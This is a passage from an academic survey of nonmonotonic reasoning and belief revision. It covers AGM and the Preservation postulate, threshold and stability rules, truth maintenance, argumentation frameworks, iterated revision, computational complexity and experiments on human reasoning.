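4. Steps 2 and 3 together give 1 − t < t², which holds only if t is greater than (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618.

With a threshold at or below this level, a reasoner whose initial beliefs meet the two conditions never violates Preservation. She also satisfies it at a threshold of 1, and AGM's defenders, including Gärdenfors, have often presented AGM as a theory about certainties.

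The lower range is of limited use, because a threshold of 0.618 allows a 38% chance of error. Shear and Fitelson show that if a true belief has value r and a false one has value −w, belief has a positive expected value when its probability is above w/(r + w). A threshold of 0.618 therefore treats an error as only about 1.6 times as bad as a true belief is good, whereas a threshold of 0.95 treats it as 19 times as bad. They also prove that whenever AGM and the threshold rule disagree about news consistent with such beliefs, the AGM reasoner ends up with all the threshold reasoner's beliefs and some more. They conclude that AGM is riskier.

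Simply adding the And rule to a threshold makes matters worse. In an example from Lin and Kelly, three lottery tickets have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of winning, and the threshold is 3/4. The reasoner accepts that tickets 2 and 3 will each lose, and infers that ticket 1 will win. Then the organisers withdraw ticket 3. The probability that ticket 1 will win rises to 2/3, but the probability that ticket 2 will lose falls to 2/3, so she has to give up both conclusions, even though she expected ticket 3 to lose and its withdrawal makes ticket 1 more likely to win. Using different thresholds for different propositions can prevent this, but Lin and Kelly show that reasoning by cases can then fail.

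### Keeping Preservation and losing Or

Under Leitgeb's stability rule, a reasoner accepts the strongest proposition that stays probable whatever compatible evidence comes in. Mierzewski's 2025 paper shows that if she updates her probabilities by conditioning and reapplies this rule each time, she keeps both Preservation and Rational Monotony. If no compatible evidence could make X improbable before she learned E, none can afterwards, because learning E and then F is the same as learning "E and F". In the Ford example, with a stability threshold of 1/2, she accepts outright that Nogot owns a Ford, since its probability of 0.52 is more than the other two combined. The news that he doesn't own one contradicts her beliefs, so Preservation does not apply.

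She also keeps Reflexivity, And and Cautious Monotony, but she loses Or, Cut and Inclusion. Suppose three suspects, Ann, Bob and Carol, have probabilities of guilt of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. She accepts "Ann or Bob did it", because each of them is more likely to be guilty than Carol. When she learns for certain that it was Ann or Bob, Ann's probability rises to 0.53, so she accepts that Ann did it. Learning something she already believed has given her a new belief that does not follow from her old ones and the news. No ordering of situations by plausibility can produce this result, because if the cases where Ann or Bob is guilty were already the most plausible, ruling out Carol would change nothing.

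The Or rule can fail even when the two cases are a proposition and its negation. Suppose an agent knows that an urn contains four red, three green and three blue balls. If she learned that the ball drawn was green, she would conclude that it was not blue. If she learned that it was not green, she would conclude that it was red, and so not blue. But before learning either, she does not accept that it is not blue. Mierzewski suggests a possible excuse, that A |~ B describes what she would believe after actually learning A, and she has not yet learned anything. This explains how she reaches her beliefs, but it is still odd to wait for an answer before accepting a conclusion she knows she will reach either way.

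A weaker form of Or still holds. A reasoner may reason by cases from A and B if B is true in every situation she would dismiss on learning A, and A is true in every situation she would dismiss on learning B. Suppose she would conclude that an animal has no fur if she learned that it lays eggs, and also if she learned that it is venomous. If the platypus is the only animal she dismisses in each case, she may draw the same conclusion from "it lays eggs or it is venomous", because the platypus both lays eggs and is venomous.

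Mierzewski's main result is a representation theorem. Let σ(E) be the strongest proposition that a reasoner accepts after learning E. With finitely many situations and a stability threshold of 1/2, some probability distribution that gives every situation a positive probability generates σ by the stability rule if and only if

1. σ(E) is contradictory only if E is;
2. σ(E) implies E;
3. σ obeys Rational Monotony;
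4. σ obeys the weaker form of Or; and
5. the comparisons of probability implied by σ are coherent.

The last condition uses what she would accept to compare probabilities. If she would accept a single situation *w* on learning "*w* or X", where X does not include *w*, then *w* must be more probable than X. If she would not, X must be at least as probable as *w*. If two lists of propositions are paired off, and each situation appears equally often in both lists, their total probabilities must be equal. So if each proposition in the first list is at least as probable as its partner, none can be more probable than its partner.

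The theorem describes this way of changing beliefs without mentioning particular probabilities, but its fifth condition is much closer to arithmetic than anything in System P. Mierzewski also proves that different thresholds generate different sets of possible revisions, and gives a more general theorem whose conditions depend on the threshold. A reasoner who uses the stability rule therefore has to include the threshold in her logic.

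### What each position gives up

Leitgeb prefers to keep AGM and let the threshold for belief change. In the urn example with the red square, his reasoner can keep believing that the object is not a red square after the probability of this falls to 2/3, as long as she lowers her threshold to match. Mierzewski objects that she has no clear reason to lower it unless she already accepts AGM.

| Rule | And | Inclusion | Preservation | Main cost |
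|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only certainties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost no beliefs about the world |
| Accept the likeliest answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No suspending judgment, except in ties |
| Fixed threshold | No | Yes | No | Conclusions that may not be combined |
| Lin and Kelly's odds rule | Yes | Yes | No | Some very improbable beliefs |
| Stability rule, applied afresh | Yes | No | Yes | Failures of reasoning by cases |
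| AGM with a movable threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | No fixed standard for belief |

Preservation is reasonable for statements that a reasoner treats as certain. For conclusions she accepts at some risk, the black ball and Ford examples are good reasons to give up preservation, because evidence can weaken a belief without contradicting it. But she then has to reconsider whether Tweety flies when she learns that Tweety is red. Under the odds rule, she keeps her conclusion only if red birds are still sufficiently more likely to fly than not, which she has to know or assume.

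## Whether a reasoner must keep its reasons and its rankings

A reasoner who may have to withdraw a conclusion needs to know more than what she concluded. A list that contains "Tweety flies" does not show whether she saw Tweety fly or only assumed it because Tweety is a bird, and this matters when she hears that Tweety is a penguin. Some theorists would have her also store her reasons for each belief, while others would have her store a ranking of beliefs or situations.

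### Same beliefs, different bases

A reasoner's *belief base* contains only the sentences she holds independently of her other beliefs. Her belief set also contains everything that follows from those sentences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob have views about a proposal to subsidise the steel industry. Let p be "the Liberal Party will support the proposal" and q be "Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it".

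- Abe's base is {p, q}.
- Bob's base is {p, p ↔ q}. He believes that the party will support the proposal, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it.

Abe and Bob have the same belief set, because p and p ↔ q imply q, while p and q imply p ↔ q. Then both men learn that the party will not support the proposal. Abe gives up p but keeps q, so he still believes that Smith will vote for it. Bob gives up p, keeps p ↔ q, and concludes that she will not.

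AGM can also describe the two men by giving them different rankings. Abe's ranking puts q above p ↔ q, and Bob's does the reverse. So AGM too has to store something besides the belief set. Unlike the rankings, the bases show why the men react differently.

A base also prevents some beliefs from returning without a reason. Suppose a woman reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Then a reliable source says that Cleopatra did have a child. AGM's theory of contraction includes a disputed postulate called *recovery*, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. The woman would therefore believe again in both the son and the daughter, because her belief set included "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which followed from her belief in the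 son, and she kept this conditional when she gave up the rest. If her base contains only "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", she removes both, and learning that Cleopatra had a child doesn't restore either.

Bases have their own weakness when a reasoner changes them more than once. Doyle points out that Nebel's method can replace the whole base with a single new sentence. If a reasoner's base is "Ann is coming" and "Bob is coming", and she has to give up the belief that both are coming, she is left with "Ann or Bob is coming". She may later find that she had no reason to doubt that both were coming, but the base no longer contains the two original sentences.

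### Recording what supports what

A belief base works well when beliefs follow from one another by deduction. But "Tweety flies" does not follow deductively from "Tweety is a bird". If the reasoner just adds "Tweety flies" to her base, she loses the record that she believes it because Tweety is a bird.

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that keeps such connections, the *truth maintenance system*. It labels a statement *in* if it currently accepts it and *out* if it does not. "Out" does not mean false. Each *justification* for a statement has two lists, one of statements that must be in and one of statements that must be out. A statement is in if at least one of its justifications has every statement on both lists labeled as required.

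Suppose the program takes it for granted that Tweety is a bird and keeps records for three other statements.

| Statement | Must be in | Must be out | At first | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a penguin | No justification yet | No justification yet | Out | In |
| Tweety flies | Nothing | Tweety is a penguin | In | Out |
| The pen needs a roof | Tweety flies | Nothing | In | Out |

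When someone reports that Tweety is a penguin, the program

1. gives "Tweety is a penguin" a justification with two empty lists, which puts it in;
2. finds that the only justification for "Tweety flies" now fails, and puts that statement out; and
3. finds that "the pen needs a roof" has lost its support, and puts it out too.

If the report turns out to be about another bird, the program removes the report and both conclusions return, because their justifications are still on record. If the conclusion about the roof had had a second justification, such as cats in the neighbourhood, the program would have kept it throughout. Doyle explains that a program can do this because it records what it computed each piece of information from.

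The program also has to avoid circular support. If "Tweety flies" and "Tweety has strong wings" were each justified only by the other, the program could accept both without evidence. Doyle's system therefore requires every chain of support to end in a justification that depends on no other belief.

When several assumptions together lead to a contradiction, the program can use these records to trace it back to them, but it still needs some way to choose which one to give up. The records also do not show why "Tweety is a penguin" must be out. Being a penguin might be evidence that Tweety cannot fly, or it might only remove the reason for thinking that Tweety can.

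### Two ways to defeat an argument

Pollock made this distinction central to his theory. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An *undercutting defeater* is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies illustrate the difference with an object that looks red. Any reason to think that the object is not red is a rebutting defeater. If the observer learns instead that red lights are shining on the object, she has an undercutting defeater, because white things also look red in red light. The dim light on Pollock's grey wall is an undercutting defeater too.

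If two equally strong arguments rebut each other, Pollock's reasoner accepts neither conclusion, as in his treatment of the lottery. An undercutting defeater can break the tie. In one example, Boris has spots on his fingers, and 95% of people with such spots have a certain disease. But he has no fever, and only 5% of people with spots and no fever have it. The two statistics support opposite conclusions equally strongly. Under Pollock's rule, a figure for a narrower class undercuts a different figure for a broader one, so the reasoner concludes that Boris does not have the disease.

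Unlike the argument about Tweety, each argument about Boris has an uncertainty premise. A reasoner who stores the whole argument can therefore look up how strong the statistics were, even though her conclusion is categorical.

### Which arguments to accept

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed in 1995 that we can decide which arguments to accept by considering only which arguments attack which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his approach. A set of arguments is

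- *conflict-free* if no argument in the set attacks any argument in it;
- *admissible* if it is conflict-free and, whenever an argument attacks a member of the set, some member attacks that argument in return; and
- *preferred* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

Consider three arguments about the red object:

- **Colour:** it looks red, so it is red.
- **Light:** a visitor says that the lamps are red, so its looking red is no evidence.
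- **Room:** the visitor was describing another room, so we have no reason to think that these lamps are red.

Room attacks Light, and Light attacks Colour. The set containing only Colour is not admissible, because nothing in it attacks Light. The set containing Colour and Room is admissible, and it is the only preferred set. We may therefore conclude that the object is red.

There may also be several preferred sets. In an example from Pollock and Gillies, Jones says that Smith is a liar, while Smith says that Jones is a liar and that it is raining. We trust both men equally. If we accept that Smith is a liar, we must reject both his claims. If we accept that Jones is a liar, we can believe Smith about the rain. One preferred set therefore contains only the argument against Smith, and the other contains the argument against Jones and the argument for rain. A skeptical reasoner does not conclude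 that it is raining, because the argument for rain is in only one of the sets.

Yet she does not believe that Smith is a liar either. Pollock and Gillies infer that she must store some conclusions she does not accept, because they can still stop her from accepting others. Not everyone agrees that unaccepted conclusions should have this effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some formal systems let such doubts spread to further conclusions, while others block them. In a blocking system, she could ignore the unproved accusation and believe Smith about the rain.

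A skeptical reasoner may accept a conclusion if every preferred set contains some argument for it, while a stricter one requires the same argument in every set. Only the first would conclude that Nixon is politically active, because the argument in one set relies on his being a dove and the argument in the other relies on his being a hawk.

Dung's method applies to arguments of any kind, but someone must first specify which arguments attack which, including whether a weak argument counts as attacking a strong one. In Pollock's system, a defeater succeeds only if it is at least as strong as the inference it attacks.

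### The case against AGM

Pollock and Gillies argue that theories such as AGM proceed at "too high a level of abstraction". Such theories consider only what a reasoner believes and how her beliefs are logically related, and Pollock and Gillies contend that this does not determine how she should revise them.

Pollock and Gillies's best argument uses undercutting defeaters. The news about the red lights is consistent with the belief that the object is red, so AGM's fourth postulate requires the observer to keep that belief, even though she has just lost her only reason for it. Pollock and Gillies prove a weaker principle for their own theory, that she keeps all her beliefs if the new argument and everything she can infer with its help create no new defeaters.

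They also object that K ∗ A may not be well defined, because the effect of learning A depends on how she learns it. If Smith tells her that it is raining, she also has reason to believe that Smith has been near a window, which she would not have if she saw the rain herself. If she kept only the beliefs that would survive *every* way of learning A, she would have to give up everything else she believes about the world. For any such belief B, one way of learning A is to get evidence that B is false and that A is true if B is false.

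Finally, two people can hold the same beliefs with different degrees of support. Suppose two doctors believe that a patient does not have flu, one after a careful test and the other after a quick look. A moderately strong argument that the patient does have flu should change only the second doctor's mind. Pollock and Gillies conclude that revision should start from the whole network of arguments, including their strengths and the conclusions they defeat, and should add a new argument rather than a bare proposition.

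AGM's defenders can accept that a working system needs this information and still use the postulates to test its results. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, similarly describe the theory as a source of clear constraints that gives little guidance on data structures, algorithms or where preferences come from. Doyle reports that Nebel tested contraction methods against the postulates by comparing everything that follows from a belief base before and after a contraction. His basic method satisfied the first seven of AGM's eight postulates for contraction but not always the eighth, and a version that ranks the sentences in the base satisfied all eight.

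This is a good answer to the charge that AGM is too abstract, and the doctors' different rankings can account for their different reactions. It does not answer the red-light example, in which the postulate itself seems to give the wrong result. A defender could say that the observer already believed the light was normal, so the news contradicts her beliefs and the fourth postulate does not apply. But her belief set would then have to rule out every circumstance that might undercut any of her arguments, including many she has never thought of.

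AGM's success postulate, which requires a reasoner to accept all new information, faces a simpler objection. Someone who seems to see pink elephants but knows that he is hallucinating should not believe that they are there. Later theories let the reasoner reject some new information. In Makinson's *screened revision*, for example, the reasoner rejects information that contradicts a protected set of core beliefs.

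### Learning one thing after another

AGM's postulates constrain the new belief set but do not specify which ranking the reasoner should use when more news arrives. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that this allows unreasonable responses to a series of observations. They treated revision as a change to a *belief state*, which includes what the reasoner would believe after learning various things. They proposed four postulates for such changes.

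1. If B implies A, she ends up with the beliefs she would have had after learning B alone. Hearing "it is a bird" and then "it is a robin" has the same result as hearing only "it is a robin".
2. If B contradicts A, she also ends up with the beliefs she would have had after learning B alone.
3. If learning B alone would have led her to believe A, she still believes A at the end.
4. If learning B alone would not have led her to reject A, she does not reject A at the end.

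Learning A must not change how the ranking orders the situations where A is true, or how it orders those where A is false. A situation where A is true may move up relative to one where A is false, but never down.

*Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* (Jin and Thielscher, 2006) uses an example from Darwiche and Pearl. We see a strange animal that appears to be a bird. As it comes closer, we see that it is red. An expert then examines it and finds that it is a mammal. Should we still believe that it is red?

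The answer depends on how we changed our ranking when we saw the colour. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) describes three methods:

- **Natural revision** moves the most plausible situations in which the news is true to the top and leaves the rest in order.
- **Lexicographic revision** puts every situation in which the news is true above every situation in which it is false.
- **Restrained revision** does the same as natural revision, but also uses the news to break ties among the remaining situations.

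The table shows the resulting ranks, where 0 is the most plausible.

| The animal is | Before we see its colour | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a bird that is not red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red but not a bird | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| neither red nor a bird | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

After the expert's report, only the last two rows remain. Under natural revision they tie, so we no longer have an opinion about the colour. Under the other two methods, we still believe the animal is red. Keeping that belief is clearly better, because the expert's finding has nothing to do with colour.

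All three methods satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. The fourth postulate prevents the expert's report from leading us to believe that the animal is *not* red, a worse response that AGM allows, but it does not require us to keep believing that the animal is red. Jin and Thielscher therefore add a postulate of *independence*. If learning B alone would not have led us to reject A, we must still believe A after learning A and then B. This postulate excludes natural revision, which *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) also excludes from its class of admissible methods.

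Restrained and lexicographic revision can also give different results. Suppose we had believed from the start that if the animal was not a bird, it was not red, because the local mammals are all brown. We see that it is red, and then the expert says that it is a mammal. Under lexicographic revision, we conclude that it is a red mammal, but under restrained revision, we return to our earlier view and conclude that it is not red. Jin and Thielscher consider lexicographic revision suitable only for someone with full confidence in the new evidence. We should probably trust our eyes if we saw the animal clearly in daylight, and what we knew about the local mammals if we only glimpsed it at dusk, but the ranking and the word "red" do not record how well we saw it.

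The second postulate is also open to dispute, but it prevents news that is later reversed from doing lasting damage. Suppose a reasoner who believes that it is raining in Lima hears that Tweety is a penguin, and then that Tweety is not. Under full meet revision, the contradiction would remove her belief about Lima. The second postulate requires her to keep it, because hearing only that Tweety is not a penguin would not have affected it.

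But suppose she has no opinion about whether Tweety or another bird, Polly, can fly. A zookeeper tells her that both can, and she then learns that Tweety cannot. This contradicts the zookeeper's statement as a whole, so under the second postulate she must react as if he had never spoken, and she loses her belief about Polly. If he had told her about Tweety and Polly in two separate sentences, she could have kept that belief under restrained or lexicographic revision. It may be reasonable to doubt a zookeeper who was wrong about Tweety, but it would be equally reasonable if he had used two sentences. A record of her reasons would let her consider whether he knew about each bird separately or was guessing about both.

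Even a complete ranking of situations may not be enough to determine a whole series of revisions. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis et al., 2019) shows that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates allow more ways of revising than a theory can describe if it treats a belief state as identical to such a ranking. Two reasoners with the same ranking could change it differently when they learn the same thing.

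### What each record leaves out

| What the reasoner stores | What it tells her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Belief set | What she accepts | Which beliefs depend on others, and which to give up first |
| Belief base | Which beliefs she holds in their own right | Support that is not deductive |
| Justifications, as in Doyle's system | Which conclusions have lost their support | How strong the support was |
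| Dung's attacks | Which arguments she can defend together | What the arguments say, and why one attacks another |
| Pollock's network of arguments | Why she drew or rejected each conclusion, and how strong each argument is | How small risks add up over several steps |
| Ranking of situations | What she would believe after any one piece of news | Where the order came from, and how to change it |

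A reasoner uses her reasons and her rankings for different purposes. When a report that a bird is a penguin turns out to be about another bird, she needs her reasons to know which conclusions to restore. When several well-supported assumptions conflict, she needs a ranking, or some other measure of strength, to decide which to give up. To change that ranking sensibly, she must also judge how reliable each new report is, which she can do only if she has recorded where it came from.

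## Computing cost, error rates and human reasoning

A reasoner can store her reasons and rankings without storing any probabilities. Supporters of this approach say that it saves work, still gives mostly correct conclusions, and matches how people reason.

### Whether leaving out probabilities saves work

Computer scientists judge how hard a kind of problem is by how fast the work can grow as the problem gets bigger. They call a problem tractable if some program solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the time never exceeds some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a program for *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a set of sentences can all be true together. Fifty yes-or-no facts allow about 10¹⁵ situations, and in the worst case every known method has to search a large share of them.

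Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems in which anyone with the right evidence can check a "yes" answer quickly. Here the evidence is a situation in which all the sentences are true. Ordinary deduction without quantifiers such as "every" belongs to co-NP, the class in which anyone with the right evidence can check a "no" answer quickly. A situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false shows that the conclusion does not follow. Both problems are *complete* for their classes, meaning they are as hard as any problem in them.

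In 1992 the computer scientist Georg Gottlob showed that default logic is harder than deduction, even without quantifiers. Deciding whether some extension contains a conclusion is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. A program can guess which defaults apply and check the guess with satisfiability tests, but even if it got the test results instantly, it could face 2ⁿ possible guesses for n defaults. Deciding whether *every* extension contains the conclusion is complete for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ, because one extension without the conclusion is enough to prove that the answer is no.

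*The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* (Stillman, 1992) proves that both problems are just as hard when all the defaults are normal. Normal defaults guarantee that an extension exists, but deciding whether one exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for *semi-normal* defaults. The justification of a semi-normal default includes the conclusion and a further condition, as in Kyburg and Teng's rule that a bird flies if it is not known to be a penguin.

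Rational closure takes less computation because it involves no guessing. Each round of the ranking procedure tests every remaining default once and either removes at least one or stops. A hundred defaults therefore need at most 100 + 99 + ... + 1 = 5,050 tests. To find out whether A |~ B holds, the program then looks up the rank of A and checks whether B follows, by ordinary logic, from A and the defaults of at least that rank. Thorn and Schurz (2013) point out in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems* that this requires only satisfiability tests. Problems that a program can solve with a polynomial number of such tests form the class Δ₂ᵖ. If the defaults are as simple as "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly", each test is fast, and so is the whole procedure.

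How much computation AGM revision takes depends on how the reasoner decides what to give up. Nebel's investigator, who ranked her beliefs about the suspect in strict order, needs only one test for each belief. If all her beliefs had the same priority, she might have to consider every subset of them that is consistent with the new information and would become inconsistent with it if she added any of her other beliefs. Twenty separate conflicts, each between two beliefs, produce about a million such subsets.

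Eiter and Gottlob proved in 1992 that several standard methods of belief revision are Π₂ᵖ-complete, as *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) reports. Almeida and Casals call AGM revision "generally co-NP-complete", which understates the complexity of those methods. According to *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge*, Eiter and Gottlob also found that some methods take only polynomial time if the beliefs and the new information are both simple conditionals and the new information is short. But the revised beliefs may no longer be simple conditionals, so the next revision may not run in polynomial time.

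A series of revisions need not be much harder to compute than a single one. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, showed that determining what a reasoner would believe after several revisions is still Π₂ᵖ-complete. The problem can be easier when the revisions change a ranking. *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that a polynomial number of satisfiability tests is enough to compute the result of a sequence that mixes different ways of changing it.

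The usual tool for calculating with probabilities is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that records which facts depend directly on which others and how strongly. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact calculation in such networks is hard too. Deciding whether a probability exceeds a given level is complete for the class PP, whose typical problem is to decide whether more than half of all situations satisfy some condition, so a program has to weigh or count situations rather than find one. Seinosuke Toda proved that a program with instant answers to such questions could solve every problem described so far in polynomial time.

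| Task, without quantifiers | Class | What the class means |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deduction | co-NP | One counterexample settles the matter |
| Rational closure | Δ₂ᵖ | A polynomial number of satisfiability tests |
| Revision, by several standard methods | Π₂ᵖ | One counterexample settles it, but checking that takes satisfiability tests |
| Default logic, some extension | Σ₂ᵖ | One good guess settles it, but checking that takes satisfiability tests |
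| Default logic, every extension | Π₂ᵖ | As for revision |
| Bayesian network, probability above a level | PP | Weighing up all the situations |

In the worst case, then, leaving out probabilities reduces computation, and rational closure reduces it the most. But worst cases are a poor guide to everyday ones. If a network has no loops and each fact depends directly on only a few others, the calculation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts, and the 2ᵏ terms that Kyburg counted never arise. A large default theory with many conflicts can take far longer than such a network, and the network's answer also includes how probable the conclusion is.

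None of these classes measures the work of finding the probabilities. McCarthy's objection was mainly about this work. Defaults have a clearer advantage here, because it is easier to write "birds fly" than to find out what share of birds fly, and what share of red birds.

### Whether the conclusions are mostly right

The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn tested four systems of default reasoning on randomly generated worlds in 2012, and repeated the tests a year later with an additional way of scoring them. From the most cautious to the boldest, the systems are:

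- **O**, the six rules of Hawthorne and Makinson that hold at every threshold;
- **P**, the core rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor;
- **Z**, Pearl's equivalent of rational closure; and
- **QC**, or "quasi-classical" reasoning, which treats each default as an ordinary conditional without exceptions.

Each system allows all the conclusions of the one before it, and more. QC handles exceptions badly. For example, if all birds fly, and all penguins are birds that do not fly, then there are no penguins, so QC lets a reasoner conclude anything about them.

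Each world had four yes-or-no facts, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and so 16 possible situations. The program picked 15 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first was the probability of *a*, the next two were the probabilities of *b* when *a* is true and when it is false, and so on. The program then multiplied the relevant numbers to get the probability of each situation.

The program then considered statements such as "if *a* and not *b*, then *c*". Each side could contain one or more of the facts or their negations, but no fact could appear twice, which leaves 464 possible statements. The program chose one to four premises from the statements with a high enough probability and gave the systems the probability of each.

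Each system then drew all the conclusions it could and gave each a minimum probability. For O, this was the probability of the least probable premise used. For the others, it was 1 minus the sum of the premises' risks of error. From premises with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, O would give 0.90 and the others 0.85. The conclusion's actual probability is guaranteed to be at least this minimum for O and P, but it can be lower for Z and QC.

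Schurz and Thorn proved that Z's figure is correct if we assume that, given the "if" part of the conclusion, the ordinary conditional behind each default is at least as probable as the default itself. When we infer "red birds fly" from "birds fly", we are assuming that red birds fly at least as often as birds in general, which is almost the same as what we wanted to know.

No standard method existed for scoring conclusions that state a minimum probability, so Thorn and Schurz used several. One compares the system with guessing. Two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so the score is 1/3 minus the distance between the stated minimum and the true probability. Another uses the stated minimum as the score if it does not exceed the true probability, and otherwise subtracts points for the excess. As the first row of the table shows, the comparison with guessing penalises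 a statement that is true but cautious, so one score was not enough.

| Stated minimum | True probability | Compared with guessing | With errors punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.07 | −0.40 |

The score added in 2013 measures how useful a conclusion is for betting. Someone who accepts that B has a probability of at least r, given A, pays any price below r for a bet that returns 1 if B is true. The bet is off if A is false. If prices are random, her average gain is

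(P(B | A)² − (P(B | A) − r)²) × P(A) / 2.

A conclusion about a rare situation therefore counts for little, whether it is right or wrong.

Thorn and Schurz ran 1,000 simulations for each of 24 combinations of the number of premises and their lowest permitted probability. In every combination, the conclusions that QC added to those of Z lost points on each of the first two scores. On the betting score, QC's total was sometimes higher than Z's when the premises were weak, but its additional conclusions scored lower on average than fixed guesses that ignored the premises. Thorn and Schurz concluded that Z best balanced avoiding errors with drawing useful conclusions.

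### How orderly the world is

The random worlds in these tests were moderately orderly, so Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, controlled how orderly each world was, as measured by entropy. With 16 situations, entropy ranges from 0, when one situation is certain, to 4, when all are equally probable. The earlier worlds averaged about 2.88. If *a* and *b* always occur together, *c* and *d* always occur together, and nothing else is predictable, the entropy is 2. Thorn and Schurz regard worlds with entropy below 2 as unrealistically orderly.

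They gave the systems three premises, each with a probability of at least 0.9, and ran 1,000 simulations at each level. In worlds with an entropy of 3, O drew about 3.1 conclusions per run and P added 0.2. Most of these were apparently the three premises themselves. Z added 23 more and QC added 21 to that, but about 20 of QC's 21 had a stated minimum that was too high. The next table covers only the conclusions that Z added to those of P.

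| Entropy | Conclusions per run | Share with a minimum that was too high | Average distance from the true probability | Score with errors punished, per run | Betting score, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10.0 | 81% | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 69% | 0.14 | 3.7 | 1.29 |
| 2.5 | 30.4 | 69% | 0.21 | 2.6 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 70% | 0.26 | 1.0 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 40.2 | 74% | 0.35 | −4.0 | 3.22 |
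| 0.5 | 41.5 | 76% | 0.39 | −6.4 | 3.68 |

At every level, Z overestimated most of the probabilities, though this count includes errors as small as giving 0.86 when the truth is 0.85. Its figures were usually close in the less orderly worlds, but in very orderly ones they were off by more than a third on average, so a conclusion that Z rated at 0.9 could easily be no more likely to be true than false.

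Default reasoning is less reliable in a more orderly world. When Z infers "red birds fly" from "birds fly", it assumes that red birds are not a tiny and peculiar minority. In a very orderly world, a few situations have almost all the probability, so either the red birds or the other birds are likely to be such a minority. Thorn and Schurz estimate that about half of these inferences go wrong at an entropy of around 1.

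The betting score still rises as order increases, because the inferences that fail are mostly about rare things. Someone who wrongly believes that a rare kind of bird flies will seldom have to act on that belief. Z's additional conclusions each scored between 0.038 and 0.089 on average, compared with about 0.020 for the best method of fixed guessing.

Thorn and Schurz conclude that Z is valuable in a wide range of conditions, and they suggest that lowering the probabilities it assigns would make it more accurate. This is good evidence that a reasoner can gain by going beyond System P, but weaker evidence for leaving out probabilities, because the systems received the exact probability of every premise and assigned one to every conclusion. A reasoner who has only a list of defaults cannot make that correction, and she may not know how orderly her world is. The worlds were also tiny, and the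 program picked the premises at random. People write defaults about birds or loaded guns because they already know something about them, so their defaults may do better, or fail in other ways.

### Whether people withdraw conclusions

The best-known experiment on this question is the *suppression task*, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. Some participants read "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write". Nearly all of them concluded that she would study late. Other participants also read a second conditional, which gave either another reason for studying ("If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library") or a further requirement ("If the library stays open, she will study late in the library"). Byrne also tested the inference from "She does not have an essay to write" to "She will not study late", which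 is invalid in ordinary logic.

| Second conditional | Essay, so she will study late | No essay, so she will not study late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 46% |
| Textbooks | 96% | 4% |
| Library open | 38% | 63% |

The 38% figure is striking because the conclusion follows by deduction from the first two statements, and in a monotonic logic adding a third cannot invalidate it. Byrne took the result as evidence against the theory that people reason with built-in rules of deduction.

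Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen argue in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008) that the participants were reasoning correctly, but in a nonmonotonic logic. On their account, a participant

1. reads the first conditional as "if she has an essay to write and nothing is abnormal, she will study late";
2. assumes that nothing is abnormal unless some statement suggests a way in which it could be;
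3. learns from the sentence about the library that a closed library would be abnormal; and
4. does not know whether the library is open, and so draws no conclusion.

This is McCarthy's abnormality combined with the closed-world assumption. The closed-world assumption also explains the other column. If an essay is the only reason mentioned for studying late, a participant may assume it is the only reason and infer that the student will not study late without one. Almost nobody draws that conclusion after reading about the textbooks, because they are a second possible reason.

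The account correctly predicts which second conditional weakens which inference, but not the percentages. A simple alternative explanation is that the sentence about the library reminds participants that students with essays do not always study late, which lowers the probability they give to the first conditional. They would then have good reason to doubt the conclusion without using any special logic. Byrne's percentages alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that fewer participants will draw the conclusion when the library might be closed.

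### Whether people follow the rules of System P

The psychologists Rui Da Silva Neves, Jean-François Bonnefon and Eric Raufaste tested the rules of System P and Rational Monotony in *An Empirical Test of Patterns for Nonmonotonic Inference* (2002) and found broad support for them in people's judgments.

In *Coherence and Nonmonotonicity in Human Reasoning*, Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter (2005) reported four experiments on the inference rules And, Or and Left Logical Equivalence. They compared people's answers with the ranges that the probabilities of the premises allow. For example, if 80% of a group have one property and 70% have another, between 50% and 70% must have both. The answers agreed fairly well with these ranges. Relatively few exceeded the upper limit, although people in other experiments often judge a combination more probable than one of its parts.

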